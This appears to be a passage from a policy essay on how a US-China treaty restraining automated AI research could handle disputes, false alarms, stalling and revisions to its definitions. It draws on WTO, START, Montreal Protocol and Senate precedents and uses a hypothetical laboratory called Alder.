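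If one government's claim is enough to start three months of restraints, a worried government can act at once, but a country that is behind has a reason to raise false alarms. Its own laboratory loses only 1.5 months of progress during that time, while Alder loses six. If it could renew the claim every three months, it could stop Alder's lead from growing, so the treaty would have to limit it to perhaps one claim a year. The rule also does little about stalling, because Alder's government only has to wait out the three months.

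A government that dislikes a technical panel's finding has to persuade the government that benefits from it to reject it too, which will rarely happen. The World Trade Organization uses a similar rule, under which its members adopt a ruling on a trade dispute unless they all agree not to. Under the previous system, the losing country could block a ruling.

However, a government can obstruct the panel itself. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has had too few members to hear new cases since December 2019. The AI treaty would therefore need a panel in place from the first day and a list of replacements that both governments had approved in advance. The panel would also need an odd number of members, and the governments would probably argue at length over who held the deciding vote. If Alder withheld its records, the panel would have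 to be free to treat the condition as met, since withholding them would otherwise be the easiest way to stall.

Two months is not much time for the work. METR's staff spent about ten weeks inside Anthropic, but they were estimating a rate of progress, whereas a panel would mainly have to check who had proposed a sample of experiments and how many chip-hours those experiments had used.

A neutral arbiter could also settle disputes over wording where technical expertise is little help, such as whether changing one small setting counts as "material" direction. But the United States and China seem unlikely to accept one. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. They would be even less willing to let an outsider decide whether a leading AI laboratory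 had to slow down.

The panel looks like the best of the four. The treaty could also apply the restraints while the panel was working. Alder's country would then gain nothing by stalling, but the rival would recover three months of lead by making a false claim. If the only concern is fairness between the two competitors, applying them during the review is an improvement when more than half of all claims are likely to be true. But the two governments would be signing the treaty because they feared losing control of AI research, so they might prefer to apply the restraints even if most claims turned out to be false. To discourage false alarms, they could agree that a government whose claim the panel rejected could not make another for two years.

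A panel can decide whether Alder meets a definition but can't revise the definition. If the delegations failed to agree on a revision, the old definition would normally stay in force, so the country that benefited from it could stall. START included a warhead-counting rule that applied to some new missiles until the treaty's commission agreed on another. An AI treaty could similarly let each definition lapse after 18 months and be replaced by a fallback in the treaty. The fallback would have to be unattractive to both governments, for example by combining a lower threshold, which Alder's country would dislike, with twice as many inspections in both countries.

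### What legislatures would approve in advance

The US Senate has already approved treaties that let governments make some changes later without its consent. New START's commission could change parts of that treaty's Protocol, and the State Department listed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights and the CFE Treaty on conventional forces in Europe as other examples. The Montreal Protocol went further by letting its members, in principle, outvote the United States and bind it to deeper cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

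The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) that Congress accepted those adjustments in advance when it wrote the protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990. Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries agreed in 1997 to phase out by 2005. It told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter, even if the protocol's schedule was later tightened.

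The lawsuit was about less formal decisions, which the protocol's members could use to exempt "critical uses" of methyl bromide. In 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for the following year, of which 7,659 could be newly produced. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the members' decisions required the EPA to reduce new production further by counting existing stocks. The D.C. Circuit ruled that federal courts could not enforce such decisions as law. It reasoned that if they could, Congress would have either given an international body the power to make law or allowed treaty amendments without the Senate, and both would raise serious constitutional problems.

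If Alder were an American company, it could use the same argument against a definition that two delegations had signed in Geneva. Congress could largely avoid the problem by requiring by law that an American agency turn each agreed definition into a regulation, within limits Congress set. Alder would then have to obey the regulation, whatever the legal status of the commission's text.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, and amendments follow a similar procedure. The Communist Party's leaders control the outcome, so the committee would be unlikely to reject a treaty they wanted. China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and SOLAS, so it has accepted later changes to all three without fresh ratification. It would probably accept a commission in which it had a veto, but it might find the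 panel harder to accept, given its opposition to paying for the chemical weapons investigators.

The Senate is therefore likely to decide how much the two governments can delegate. It would probably let the commission define terms, and might let it move a threshold within a stated range. It would be much less likely to let the commission change the restraints or demand more records from companies. A mandate within these limits might read:

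> The commission may define "most", "AI research" and "material human direction", and may revise the definitions. It may choose what to measure, and may set the threshold for "most" anywhere from 50 to 65 percent. It may not change the restraints, apply them to other activities, or require records that Annex A does not list. Each government will send a signed revision to its legislature within five days. The revision takes effect 60 days after signature unless either government objects in writing. If the commission does not renew or replace a definition within 18 months, it lapses and the definition in Annex B applies. If a government claims that a developer has met the condition, the restraints apply for up to 60 days while the panel decides. The panel's finding stands unless both governments reject it.

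The 60 days in paragraph 4 would give senators time to study a revision, but only the president could object on behalf of the United States. The Senate could add a condition requiring the president to consult it first, but presidents do not always accept that such conditions limit their powers. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 with 28 conditions, President Clinton promised to carry them out but said that a condition could not change how the Constitution divides authority, according to a statement published by the Acronym Institute.

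Alder's AI systems directed 57 percent of its research computing time, so Alder would meet the condition if the commission set the threshold at 50 percent but not at 60. The range in paragraph 2 includes both thresholds, so senators who consented to the treaty would have approved either one, and the commission could choose between them without an amendment.

But the power to choose what to measure is much broader than the power to move the threshold. AI systems picked only 40 percent of Alder's experiments, so if the delegations counted experiments and ignored computing time, Alder would escape the restraints at any threshold in the range. A careful Senate would probably insist that the treaty list the permitted measures. A short list would leave less room for such a switch, but the two governments would need a ratified amendment sooner if laboratories began doing research in a way that no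 listed measure captured.
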